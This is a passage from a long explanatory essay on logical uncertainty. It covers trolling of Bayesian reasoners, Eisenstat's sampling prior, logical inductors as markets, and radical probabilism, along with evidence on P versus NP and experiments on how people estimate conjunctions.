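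Even a reasoner who knows exactly which report is coming and has far more computing power than the troll would have to become confident of the theorems themselves to be safe. This would have to happen so quickly that the reasoner's remaining doubts about all the theorems add up to a finite total. A computable, coherent prior cannot achieve this.

A fast reasoner could still prove each theorem before the troll mentions it, and then the reports would change nothing. But the reasoner's own search might go through the theorems in the same way the troll does.

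### Treating a proof as the next draw

Sam Eisenstat's *sampling prior* does not try to predict a particular selector. It models the arrival of proofs as a series of random draws. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the construction, which has four steps:

1. Give every sentence of the language a fixed positive chance of coming up, so that the chances add up to 1.
2. Draw a sentence and write it down.
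3. Draw another. If truth tables show that it contradicts the list so far, throw it away and draw again. Otherwise add it to the list.
4. Continue forever. The credence in a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere on the list.

A program can run the truth-table check in step 3, but the list may contain sentences that conflict in ways a truth table can't detect. For every sentence, either it or its negation will eventually come up.

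Demski had already used lists like this to set credences. Eisenstat interpreted the list as the order in which proofs arrive. When someone proves a sentence s, the reasoner conditions on s having come up at this point in the list, and later draws must be consistent with s. This is still Bayesian conditioning, but the trolling theorem does not apply because it is about reasoners who instead condition on s being true.

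Suppose the proofs so far neither establish x nor rule it out by truth tables. Then x could still be the next sentence to come up, and its chance of doing so is at least as high as it was originally, because discarding contradictory sentences can only raise the chances of the others. The credence in x therefore cannot be lower than x's original chance of coming up. The same goes for "not x", so the credence in x cannot be higher than 1 minus the original chance of "not x". If x and "not x" each have an original chance of 5%, the credence in x stays between 5% and 95% until x is decided, whatever the troll does.

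### What happens to A and B

Suppose a reasoner has just seen a proof that A implies B, and suppose that A, "not A", B and "not B" each have a 1/4 chance of coming up next.

| Next draw | Chance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B is true too |
| Not A | 1/4 | B is still open, with a chance of 1/2 |
| B | 1/4 | A is still open, with a chance of 1/2 |
| Not B | 1/4 | A is false too |

A turns out true in the first case and in half of the third, so its credence is 3/8. B turns out true in the first case, the third, and half of the second, so its credence is 5/8. The independence prior gives A 1/3 and B 2/3.

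The two methods differ much more in the California example. Suppose the next draw is equally likely to settle whether California is a US state in 2100 or whether the US exists then. In either case, there is a 98% chance of drawing the claim and a 2% chance of drawing its negation. The table compares the result with the earlier answers.

| Method | California is a US state | The US exists |
|---|---|---|
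| Before noticing the implication | 98% | 98% |
| Independence prior | 97.96% | 99.96% |
| Keeping the credence about California | 98% | 99.96% |
| Keeping the credence about the US | 96.04% | 98% |
| Sampling prior | 97.02% | 98.98% |

Doubt about the US roughly halves instead of falling fiftyfold. The sampling prior's answer is exactly halfway between the two answers that each keep one credence fixed. If the next draw settles the California question, the 98% for California stands and the credence in the US adjusts. If it settles the US question, the reverse happens. The reasoner doesn't know which will come first, so it averages the two answers.

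If the US question were much more likely to come up first, the answer would be close to 96.04% and 98%. That seemed the most natural answer for someone who had based their credence in the US on how long large countries tend to last. So the sampling prior, unlike the independence prior, can represent which credence should change. But the chances in the model describe how soon a proof will settle each claim, and the model gives no reason to use them as a measure of how well founded a credence is. A claim may be likely to be settled soon even if the present credence in it is only a guess.

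The sampling prior can also limit how far a claim's probability falls as the reasoner learns many of its consequences. Suppose A and "not A" each have a 1/4 chance of being drawn, and the other half is divided equally among ten further claims and their negations. The reasoner then learns, one at a time, that A implies each of the ten claims.

| Consequences of A noticed | Credence in A, independence prior | Credence in A, sampling prior |
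|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.34 |

Under the independence prior, A can be true only if all ten claims also happen to be true. But A may come up under the sampling prior before most of the ten are settled, and the remaining claims then follow from A.

### Why the credences converge

Eisenstat's prior also makes the credence in every sentence converge, even if no proof ever decides the sentence. Lower and upper bounds alone would not ensure this, because a credence could oscillate between them forever.

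To see why, choose a sentence x and a finite group of sentences large enough that the total chance of drawing a sentence from outside it is less than 1% of the chance of drawing x. If we keep drawing, x will come up before any sentence outside the group at least 99% of the time, unless draws from inside the group settle x first. Sentences outside the group therefore have almost no influence on the credence in x.

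The group is finite, so its sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values. After some point, new proofs will rule out no more of these combinations. From then on, a new theorem can affect x only through sentences outside the group, which almost never matter. We can make the remaining movement as small as we like by choosing a larger group.

The order of the proofs does not affect the final credences, because the same theorems eventually rule out the same combinations. If the reasoner sees every theorem of arithmetic in the end, the final credences are consistent with all of them.

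However, the reasoner cannot generally know when a credence has nearly settled. If a program could always work this out, it could also calculate the final credences, and no program can compute a coherent prior that is certain of every theorem. So a credence that has been steady for a long time may still change.

### How much protection the floor gives

The chances add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a floor of 1%, and at most a million can have a floor of one in a million, but a language has infinitely many sentences. A commenter on the illustrated version of Demski's post pointed out that for any range of credences short of the whole range from 0 to 1, the guarantee prevents swings across that range for only finitely many sentences. This is especially awkward for families such as "1 has the property", "2 has the property" and so on, whose sentences seem essentially the same but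 whose floors have to shrink towards zero.

In the example of the ten consequences, A kept a credence of 0.34 because it had a good chance of coming up early. If A and its negation are instead far less likely to come up than any of the ten other claims, all ten will almost certainly be settled first, and A can be true only if each of them turns out true. Its credence then falls to about 0.0005, half of what the independence prior gives. Convergence still holds, but a reasoner who has seen only these ten theorems is no better protected than under the independence prior.

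nostalgebraist had a more basic objection. The axioms of arithmetic already fix what follows from them, but the sampling prior treats open questions as if each draw settled them. Someone who learns that A implies B would normally think that this rules out some of the ways A could have been true. In the sampling model, there is no set of facts behind the draws for the theorem to tell us about. nostalgebraist also knew of no way to apply the model, even approximately, to real decisions.

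Because the chances are fixed, a reasoner with the sampling prior also cannot learn how a selector behaves. It may see a thousand theorems that all concern consequences of x and still expect the next theorem to come from the original distribution. The observer in the coin example, by contrast, gradually works out that someone is hiding tails. The commenter proposed detecting the adversary, whereas Eisenstat's prior only limits the damage an adversary can do.

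### Failed routes to P = NP

nostalgebraist's example of what the sampling prior gets wrong is the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems where a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. It is easy to check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying them all.

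The hardest problems in NP are called *NP-complete*. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP, so P would equal NP. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* that we should be about 99% confident that P and NP are different, even without a proof. Researchers have found tens of thousands of NP-complete problems and tens of thousands of problems in P. If any problem were in both groups, P would equal NP. There have been many close calls, but no one has found such a problem.

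One of Aaronson's examples is Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they include all of n items. A simple, fast method never uses more than about ln(n) times the smallest possible number of sets. Other researchers, using unrelated techniques, proved that any fast method guaranteed to beat ln(n) by a fixed percentage could be used to solve an NP-complete problem quickly. If either result had been slightly stronger, P would equal NP. Aaronson asks why the two results meet at exactly ln(n) unless P and NP are different.

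Aaronson was answering the physicist Luboš Motl, who accepted that there can be good evidence without proof in continuous mathematics, and put the probability of the Riemann hypothesis at 99.9%. But Motl denied that there can be partial evidence in discrete mathematics, because he thought every question there was independent of every other. Aaronson could not see how to separate the two, since the Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are discrete. nostalgebraist thought Motl was reasoning much as someone with the sampling prior would.

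A calculation shows how Aaronson's argument can work. Suppose we start with a credence of 1/2 in P = NP, and that if it were true, each close call would have had a 10% chance of succeeding. After 44 independent failures, our credence falls below 1%. The calculation depends on a correlation, since success must be more probable if P = NP than if P ≠ NP.

The independence prior has no such correlation. Let R be the claim that a certain route to proving P = NP works, so that R implies P = NP, and suppose both claims start with credence 1/2. Noticing the implication raises the credence in P = NP to 2/3, and learning that R is false returns it to 1/2. With the sampling prior and equal chances, the credence rises to 5/8 and then returns to 1/2. In both cases, the failed route leaves the credence in P = NP where it started, so nostalgebraist's objection applies equally to starting from independence.

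But someone who conditions in the usual way can choose a prior with the correlation built in, as Garber did for scientific theories. The sampling prior is less flexible. One could give a high chance to sentences that connect P = NP with the success of particular routes, but if "P = NP" has a 5% chance of being sampled next, the credence in it still can't fall below 5%, however many routes fail.

### How the argument has fared

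Part of Aaronson's case concerned 3SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, and the question is whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Aaronson mentioned dozens of coincidences that strongly suggested this.

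In one of them, Aaronson and two colleagues had found a fairly fast way to approximate the solutions of certain games, and a way to translate 3SAT puzzles into such games. Together these gave a method for 3SAT that was no faster than trying every assignment. A modest improvement to either would have solved 3SAT in less than exponential time. The two proofs were unrelated, and Aaronson wrote that if 3SAT did have a faster method, these coincidences would have no explanation.

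In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's method counts the solutions of 3SAT puzzles, and of similar puzzles with longer conditions, in less than exponential time. So a long series of failed attempts had pointed to a false conclusion. The coincidences about approximation, like the one for Set Cover, are separate because they concern methods much faster than the new one for 3SAT.

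In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the classes VP and VNP are different. These are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, and researchers had long regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that his credence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96% after VP and VNP were proved different.

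We can check the first of these changes by conditioning. If P = NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so refuting the hypothesis rules out only possibilities in which P ≠ NP. Someone's credence that P ≠ NP should fall from 97% to 95% if they gave the hypothesis a credence of about 41%, supposing P ≠ NP. If they gave it 90%, their credence that P ≠ NP should fall to 76%.

The hypothesis was widely believed, so Aaronson's change looks small. He may always have been less sure of it than his 2014 post suggests. He had also learned more than the fact that the hypothesis was false, and might have seen something in the new method that made a polynomial-time version seem unlikely. Or he may have loosely adjusted a rough estimate, which is how nostalgebraist thinks people usually treat their credences.

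Neither result settles whether P equals NP, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. A method can be faster than exponential and still too slow to put a problem in P, and the classes VP and VNP involve a different kind of calculation. The question was still open in early December 2026. Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, while Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

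The same post has another example of misplaced confidence. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω is 2, but he was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for it. OpenAI proved in November that ω is 9/4. The Riemann hypothesis, however, turned out to be true. Motl was wrong to say that there can be no evidence for unproved claims about discrete mathematics, but 99% now looks too high for a claim supported mainly by failed attempts to refute it.

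### Learning which rules the proofs obey

With Eisenstat's prior, a reasoner checks new sentences only against truth tables. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel, 2018) proposed a version that lets the reasoner learn other rules from the proofs it receives.

In this version, a rule is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. Checking truth tables is one such rule. Another is to trust a certain computer, which means rejecting any list that contains both "the computer printed x" and "not x". The reasoner keeps a pool of possible rules and builds the list as follows:

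1. Pick a program at random and add it to the pool if it accepts the list so far.
2. Pick a sentence s, and ask every program in the pool whether the list could continue with s or with "not s".
3. Remove the programs that run out of time or reject both.
4. Some of the remaining programs accept only s and some accept only "not s". Choose between the two at random, in proportion to the combined weight of the programs on each side.
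5. Remove the programs on the losing side and start again.

When the reasoner sees real theorems, the rules that the theorems obey stay in the pool forever. Rules that turn out wrong drop out, and their combined influence on the next choice shrinks towards zero. The reasoner could therefore come to trust a powerful computer after checking some of its results, even without being able to check the rest. Appel's version also allows uncertainty about large 3SAT puzzles, whereas Eisenstat's prior requires certainty about them because a truth table settles them, even if the table is far too large to write out.

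Appel acknowledged that he had only informal arguments for most of the good properties, and he soon found a flaw in one of them. A correct rule can lead to a list that it does not allow to continue with either s or "not s", and the program then drops out. A reasoner who looks far enough ahead becomes nearly certain that such a rule will eventually stop applying, even if it has always held so far.

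The other difficulty also affects Eisenstat's version. Both priors rely on every sentence or its negation coming up within a fairly predictable time, so that a program can approximate the credences. But a reasoner who knows about undecidable sentences should expect never to see them proved or disproved. Appel did not yet see how to combine that expectation with the rest of the method.

### Listening to an honest speaker

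In 2020 Demski showed that the difficulty extends to anyone who tries to take full account of where their evidence comes from. He considered a listener who hears a series of statements and distinguishes "x" from "the speaker says x". It seems reasonable for the listener to meet three conditions:

- The listener is sure that whatever the speaker says is true.
- The listener gives at least a little credence to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a program could produce.
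- The listener's credences are coherent, and a program can calculate them.

No listener can meet all three. Suppose the listener gives a credence of one in a million to the speaker reciting the theorems of arithmetic one after another. If the listener is certain that the speaker is honest, they must also give a credence of at least one in a million to all the theorems being true together. As with the predictable troll, no computable and coherent credences can satisfy that requirement.

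The speaker can be as simple as a short program that recites the theorems, and the listener might predict every statement correctly. The hard part is working out what the statements imply about x, which could require knowing everything the speaker will ever say.

Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction by failing the second condition. A reasoner who uses it is certain that every sentence will eventually be stated or contradicted, and so gives zero credence to the possibility that the speaker recites only the theorems of arithmetic.

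## Giving up conditioning on proofs

Eisenstat's prior keeps conditioning but changes what the reasoner conditions on. Another response to trolling is to stop requiring reasoners to condition on proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats credences as market prices and requires only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. The reasoner may respond to a new theorem in any way that meets this standard.

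### A market in sentences

Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 60 cents represents a credence of 0.6. A theorem prover adds theorems to a public list. It may be very slow, but it eventually lists every theorem.

A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the prices so far. Traders have to be efficient, meaning that a program can compute their strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

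Many shares will never pay out, because their sentences can be neither proved nor disproved. To value a trader's holdings, we therefore consider every assignment of truth values that we cannot rule out with truth tables, given the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all these assignments, the possible losses on its holdings are bounded but the possible gains are not. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

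For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears after 20 days, the trader has risked $10. From then on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day and exploits the market. A trader who buys a share a day in an undecidable sentence does not exploit the market, because their possible losses also grow without limit.

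Traders can profit from undecidable sentences by combining them. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader who spends $5 on ten shares of x at 20 cents each and ten shares of y at 30 cents each. If "x or y" then turns out to be a theorem, the shares are worth at least $10 together, even if neither x nor y is ever proved on its own.

The Dutch book against the egg buyer is a trade of this kind, and it guarantees a profit once "if A, then B" is on the list. A logical inductor cannot allow this trade every day, so it must eventually stop pricing A above B. This requirement is weaker than de Finetti's standard, under which the buyer fails by taking a single sure loss to a bookie who knows more logic.

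### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can produce such a market for any theorem prover. Each day, the program adds more traders to the market from a list of all efficient traders, limiting how much each can lose. It combines their orders into those of a single large trader, then looks for prices at which this trader would buy and sell almost nothing.

Such prices exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 70, they must do neither at some price in between. Without this rule, a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Traders would all buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and all sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false.

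A simplified market shows how this affects the egg buyer's credences. Suppose some traders think A is worth 60 cents, and buy or sell more shares the further the price is from that. Others trade B in the same way, but think it is worth 30 cents. Then a rich trader notices that A implies B, and sells A and buys B until their prices meet.

| | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone notices the implication | 0.60 | 0.30 |
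| After, with equal money behind both prices | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After, with three times as much money behind A | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| After, with three times as much money behind B | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| *Conditioning from the independence prior* | 0.31 | 0.52 |

This calculation doesn't use joint credences. It depends on how much money is behind each price, and in the full algorithm traders who have done well can afford larger trades. The money behind a price therefore partly represents how well founded the credence is, which the independence prior leaves out.

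In the California example, both prices start at 98 cents, so the rich trader has no trade to make on the implication alone. But suppose other traders price "the US exists without California" at 2 cents. Given the implication, one share of this claim plus one share of the California claim is worth as much as one share of "the US exists", but the pair costs $1 and the single share costs 98 cents. If all three prices have equal money behind them, trading moves California to about 97.3 cents, the US to 98.7, and the US without California to 1.3, so doubt about the US falls by a third instead of fiftyfold.

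But these results depend on the traders. The definition of a logical inductor does not specify how much money each trader starts with, so it does not determine whether A should fall or B should rise.

### What logical inductors learn

The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent and consistent with every theorem. If A provably implies B, B's limiting price is at least as high as A's, even if both are undecidable.

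Demski had already found a program whose credences were coherent in the limit, so the main advantage of logical inductors is that they learn patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program proves it for a given input, but takes longer and longer as the inputs grow. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n increases. If the price kept falling to 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time and profit once the proof was found.

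Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy evaluating the work of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for producing correct formulas without proofs. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that he could not yet prove.

Distant digits of pi have no known pattern of this sort. Consider a list of claims that certain digits are 7, at positions that grow too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. About a tenth of the claims should be true. If no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a group of these claims with a different proportion of true ones, then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. The theorem assumes this unpredictability, which nobody has proved for pi.

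The theorem about frequencies also requires the proportion of true claims to settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a block say that the same distant digit is even. A reasoner who cannot compute the digits should give each sentence a credence of 1/2. But if the tenth block's digit is even, all billion sentences in that block are true, and the reasoner will look badly miscalibrated. The overall proportion of true sentences never stops swinging, so the theorem does not apply.

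### Two sentences with no recognised connection

None of these results requires a logical inductor to start by treating unrelated sentences as independent. On any given day, its credence in "A and B" could be anything. If someone replaced all its prices for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed prices all but finitely many sentences at 0 on any given day, so "A and B" and its negation may both start at 0.

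Independence can emerge later if the frequencies support it. "A and B" is itself a sentence, so the theorem about frequencies applies to lists of such sentences. Suppose each claim on a list is that a certain distant digit of pi and the next digit are both 7. If about 1% of these claims are true and no efficient strategy can do better than that figure, the price approaches 1 cent, which is 0.1 × 0.1. The inductor learns this price from the frequency of true claims rather than by multiplying, so the price would have approached 3 cents if 3% of the claims had been true.

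Now let A be the claim that a digit is 7, and B the claim that the same digit is odd. Their prices approach 10 and 50 cents. The price of "A and B" approaches 10 cents, although independence would give 5. The price of "A and not B" approaches zero, because every such claim can be refuted. Conditioning from the independence prior would move both credences away from the correct frequencies, as it did for the numbers from 1 to 600.

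For undecidable sentences A and B, the final credence in "A and B" has to be coherent with the final credences in A and B, but it need not be their product. No theorem could require it to be the product for every pair of logically unrelated sentences. Suppose A and B have final credences of 0.6 and 0.3, and all four combinations of their truth values are consistent with arithmetic. If A and B are independent, the credence that both are true is 0.18 and the credence that both are false is 0.28, so the credence in C, the claim that they have the same truth value, is 0.46. All four combinations of truth values for A and C are also consistent with arithmetic, so independence would require a credence of 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.276 in "A and C". But A and C are both true exactly when A and B are both true, so that credence has to be 0.18.

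So a logical inductor learns independence where it holds across many similar cases, but it doesn't have to assume independence for one unfamiliar pair. The egg buyer has only one such pair, unless they can find a suitable list of similar claims to compare it with.

### Why a troll cannot keep the prices moving

The trolling theorem applies to reasoners who condition on each theorem they see, which a logical inductor need not do. When "x implies t" appears on the list, the new price of x can differ from the old price of "x and (x implies t)" divided by the old price of "x implies t".

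If a troll kept pushing the price of x below 40 cents and then above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high. The trader would earn at least 20 cents per swing and never have more than one share at risk. An inductor's price therefore cannot swing like this forever. The result holds for any computable sequence of theorems, including one from a troll that uses a program to choose each theorem based on the prices so far.

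A troll might instead try to push the price of an undecidable sentence steadily towards zero. A trader could then buy one share when the price first fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. The shares would cost less than $1 in total, but their number would grow without limit, and so would the possible gains, since the sentence might be true. The final price must therefore be above zero and, by the same argument applied to the sentence's negation, below $1.

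These guarantees concern only the long run, so a troll can still move the price of x between 1 and 99 cents a million times before it settles. The sampling prior at least sets fixed limits on the probability of each undecided sentence from the start.

### No useful bound on the waiting time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *New paper* (2016), which called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)". Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The program has to search for suitable prices across many sentences at once, while more traders join every day.

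A faster computer would not remove the uncertainty about when to trust the prices. As with the sampling prior, no program can compute the final prices or determine, in general, how long a price takes to get close to its final value. The prices may also be incoherent at every finite time. Even the results about learning patterns promptly do not establish when the learning starts.

Commenters on *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* debate how much this matters. A defender points out that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run, and sees the algorithm as a proof that certain goals are achievable. Another replies that such results are encouraging when they suggest that a practical method exists. For example, a method whose running time grows as the twelfth power of the problem's size might lead to a faster one. But if no computable bound on the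 waiting time is possible, it is harder to take the prices seriously at any particular time.

Requiring all traders to stop making large profits by a certain day would be too strict, because some efficient traders have hard-to-compute facts written into their programs. But each trader's total gain has a limit that depends on its starting money. A trader that starts with a thousandth of the market's money, for example, can multiply it by roughly a thousand at most. This limits how much the market can lose in total through its mistakes, but not when the mistakes happen. The limit is most useful if the traders that start with the most money use strategies that are likely to matter.

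Logical inductors also have to give up an attractive property, eventual certainty in a general claim that they can check case by case but cannot prove. If the reasoners in Christiano's puzzle were logical inductors, their credence in the claim would settle below 1 as they checked more and more cases, because the claim is undecidable. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can become certain of all such claims while also being coherent in the limit.

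### Demski's case for other kinds of update

A defender of conditioning can object that a reasoner who updates in any other way will lose money. Suppose the egg buyer's credence in A, given that "if A, then B" is true, is 0.31, but a bookie knows that on learning the conditional the buyer will move to 0.45. The bookie pays the buyer $31 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true. They agree to cancel the deal if the buyer does not learn the conditional, so in that case the bookie loses nothing. If the buyer does learn it, the bookie sells the ticket back for $45 and makes $14.

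Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) replies that the bookie has to know in advance how the buyer will update. A bookie who doesn't know whether the credence will end up above or below 0.31 cannot tell whether to buy or sell. It is no surprise that someone can profit from knowing something the buyer doesn't. The argument therefore shows only that people who can predict their own updates should condition.

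Richard Jeffrey used the term *radical probabilism* for the view that credences should be coherent at each time but need not change by conditioning. He doubted that people are ever completely certain of what they observe, and thought they can reasonably change their minds without being able to cite a new fact that explains the change. He was not concerned with logical uncertainty.

Demski imagines an opponent who wants to build a reasoning machine. The opponent argues that the machine's updates must follow some formula, and any formula is predictable, so it seems that the machine should condition after all. But someone can know a formula without knowing its result until they calculate it. Thinking longer changes credences in ways the thinker could not have foreseen, as happens when people learn logical facts. A bookie with a much faster computer could still run the formula first and exploit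 the machine. Logical inductors have the same weakness, since their definition rules out exploitation only by efficient traders.

Even when a person updates without conditioning, their present credence should equal the average credence they expect to have later. They should also eventually stop changing their mind, which conditioning does not guarantee. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the person has credence 1/2 in each hypothesis, and the next toss raises one of these credences to 2/3. This happens infinitely often, so the credences never settle. Demski thinks that a rational person would notice the pattern and start reacting less to each toss.

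The obvious remedy is to include the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but a prior that assumes independent tosses would fail again if the coin landed heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on. Demski was not sure whether one could always repair the prior, but suspected that any general repair would be either uncomputable or very crude.

Giving up conditioning also allows updates on uncertain logical evidence, such as a quick test suggesting that a number is very likely prime. In such cases, *Jeffrey's rule* sets a new credence in one claim and leaves all credences conditional on that claim, or on its negation, unchanged. If the egg buyer becomes only 90% sure of "if A, then B", the rule gives credences of 0.38 in A and 0.47 in B.

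Unlike conditioning, this rule can give results that depend on the order of the updates. In Demski's example, two related claims, A and B, each start at 50%. Raising B to 60% and then A to 60% leaves B at about 61.5%, while the reverse order leaves A at about 61.5% and B at 60%. Multiplying the odds on each claim by 3/2 instead, as if one had received evidence of that strength, puts both claims at about 62% in either order.

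Demski thinks some changes of mind are unreasonable. A person can trust the result of thinking carefully without trusting the result of taking a pill that alters their beliefs. But people cannot fully describe the kind of thinking they trust, and Jeffrey's theory does not explain where good updates come from. Logical induction is one detailed account, in which updates come from traders that gain or lose money.

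### The practical problem

nostalgebraist did not think that logical inductors solve the problem of using probabilities in real decisions, though the remark was only an aside. The existence of research on logical induction was, for nostalgebraist, a sign that the lack of logical omniscience is a real problem for Bayesians.

The doubt seems justified for the California example. Someone who wants to know today how likely the US is to exist in 2100 has limited time and no list of similar claims to learn from. They also have to choose which connections are worth thinking about, since each one takes effort. The algorithm does not make such choices, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot concentrate on the claims that matter to a decision or stop once the answer is clear enough.

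Logical induction describes nostalgebraist's situation better than conditioning does in one respect. Conditioning requires a new fact, but a logical inductor's prices can take a long time to reflect a theorem that is already on the public list. The theory therefore allows for a person who knows the implication but has not yet used it, although it does not specify which credence they should change when they do.

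*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests a different use. It discusses programs that cooperate with each other only if they can prove a certain statement within a time limit. Such a program treats a statement it has nearly proved the same as one it has no reason to believe. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability to unproved statements.

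## What people, language models and prediction markets do with related claims

An experiment could also test whether anyone starts from the independence prior. The experimenter would need to find people who have overlooked a relation between two claims, ask them how probable each claim is and how probable it is that both are true, and compare the last answer with the product of the other two.

Incoherent answers alone don't show that people assume independence. The egg buyer's probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B are incoherent because A implies B, whatever the buyer thinks about "A and B". The buyer may have multiplied the two probabilities, used another rule, or formed no opinion about the combination. The table shows what four simple rules would give.

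| Rule | Credence in "A and B" | What that leaves for "B and not A" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Take the lower credence | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average, with 80% of the weight on the lower credence | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Average | 0.45 | −0.15 |

Both kinds of averaging make "A and B" more probable than B, which psychologists call a *conjunction error*. The rules are hard to tell apart when both credences are extreme. In the California example, multiplying gives 96% and the other three rules all give 98%, a difference that rounding could hide.

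### People who split the difference

In the best-known example of the conjunction error, participants read Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and ranked "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first claim implies the second, so these participants made the same mistake as the egg buyer, though with an implication that is much easier to see. We can't tell from their rankings whether they multiplied probabilities.

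In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) asked 39 people online about 16 pairs of real events. For each pair, participants estimated the chance of the first event, the second, and both. In half the pairs the first event made the second more likely, and in the other half less likely, so multiplying the two separate chances was never the correct way to get the chance of both.

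The answers violated the laws of probability on 56% of trials. On 28% of trials they satisfied the conjunction rule and came within 5% of the product. Otherwise people tended to average their two estimates. The table compares the average answers, in percent, with three of the rules.

| Events | First | Second | Both | Product | Lower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorist attack; large fall in terrorism | 39 | 27 | 26 | 11 | 27 | 33 |
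| US opens its borders; English becomes its official language | 15 | 46 | 26 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Economic upturn; Obama's re-election | 36 | 55 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 46 |
| *Mean of all 16 pairs* | 40 | 37 | 33 | 15 | 33 | 39 |

For every pair of events, people's average estimate of the probability that both happen is above the product of the two separate probabilities. In eight of the pairs, one event makes the other less likely, so the right answer is below the product. The product averages 13% for these eight pairs, but people's estimates average 29%.

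Taking the lower estimate matches the overall mean but fails badly for the open-borders pair. A group in which some people average and others multiply could produce the same mean, so group averages cannot show which rule individuals used.

*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) compared the rules person by person. Participants watched a computer draw marbles from boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box and the chance of drawing certain kinds from two boxes. The draws were independent, so there was no relation to overlook and multiplying was correct. If people naturally assume independence, they should multiply in this task.

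Most people did not multiply. Nilsson and colleagues tested multiplication against the weighted average in the first table, leaving out participants whose repeated answers were too inconsistent to analyse. The weighted average predicted 14 of 19 people better in the first round and 13 of 21 in the second. In another experiment, it did better for 18 of 21 people who had to remember their estimates for single boxes. In a second group, who could see their estimates on the screen, it did better for only 10 of 20, and the two rules did equally well for one person.

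People therefore seem to multiply probabilities when they have the numbers in front of them. In a similar result from Khemlani and colleagues, participants broke the laws of probability on 51% of trials when they had already estimated the separate events, and on 62% when they were asked about both events first.

Averaging the probabilities of two claims, like multiplying them, ignores how the claims are related. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) reports that conjunction errors are almost as common for unrelated events as for related ones. So people may often overlook relations, as the independence prior assumes, but have different joint credences from the ones it assigns.

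Conditioning, which the commenter's method relies on, does not repair a joint credence that came from averaging. If the egg buyer gives "A and B" 0.36, conditioning on the implication gives A a credence of 0.47 and B 0.39, so A is still more probable than B. The method works only if the four starting credences are coherent with one another, and many of these participants' credences were not.

A rival explanation, from *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), is that people follow probability theory but random noise disturbs their answers, so someone who multiplies probabilities might appear not to. Nilsson and colleagues checked whether people whose repeated answers varied more also made more conjunction errors, and found almost no correlation. In the second experiment, the six people who made the error more than 90% of the time gave the most consistent answers. This counts against noise as the main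 cause, though averaging a person's answers does not necessarily cancel out the noise.

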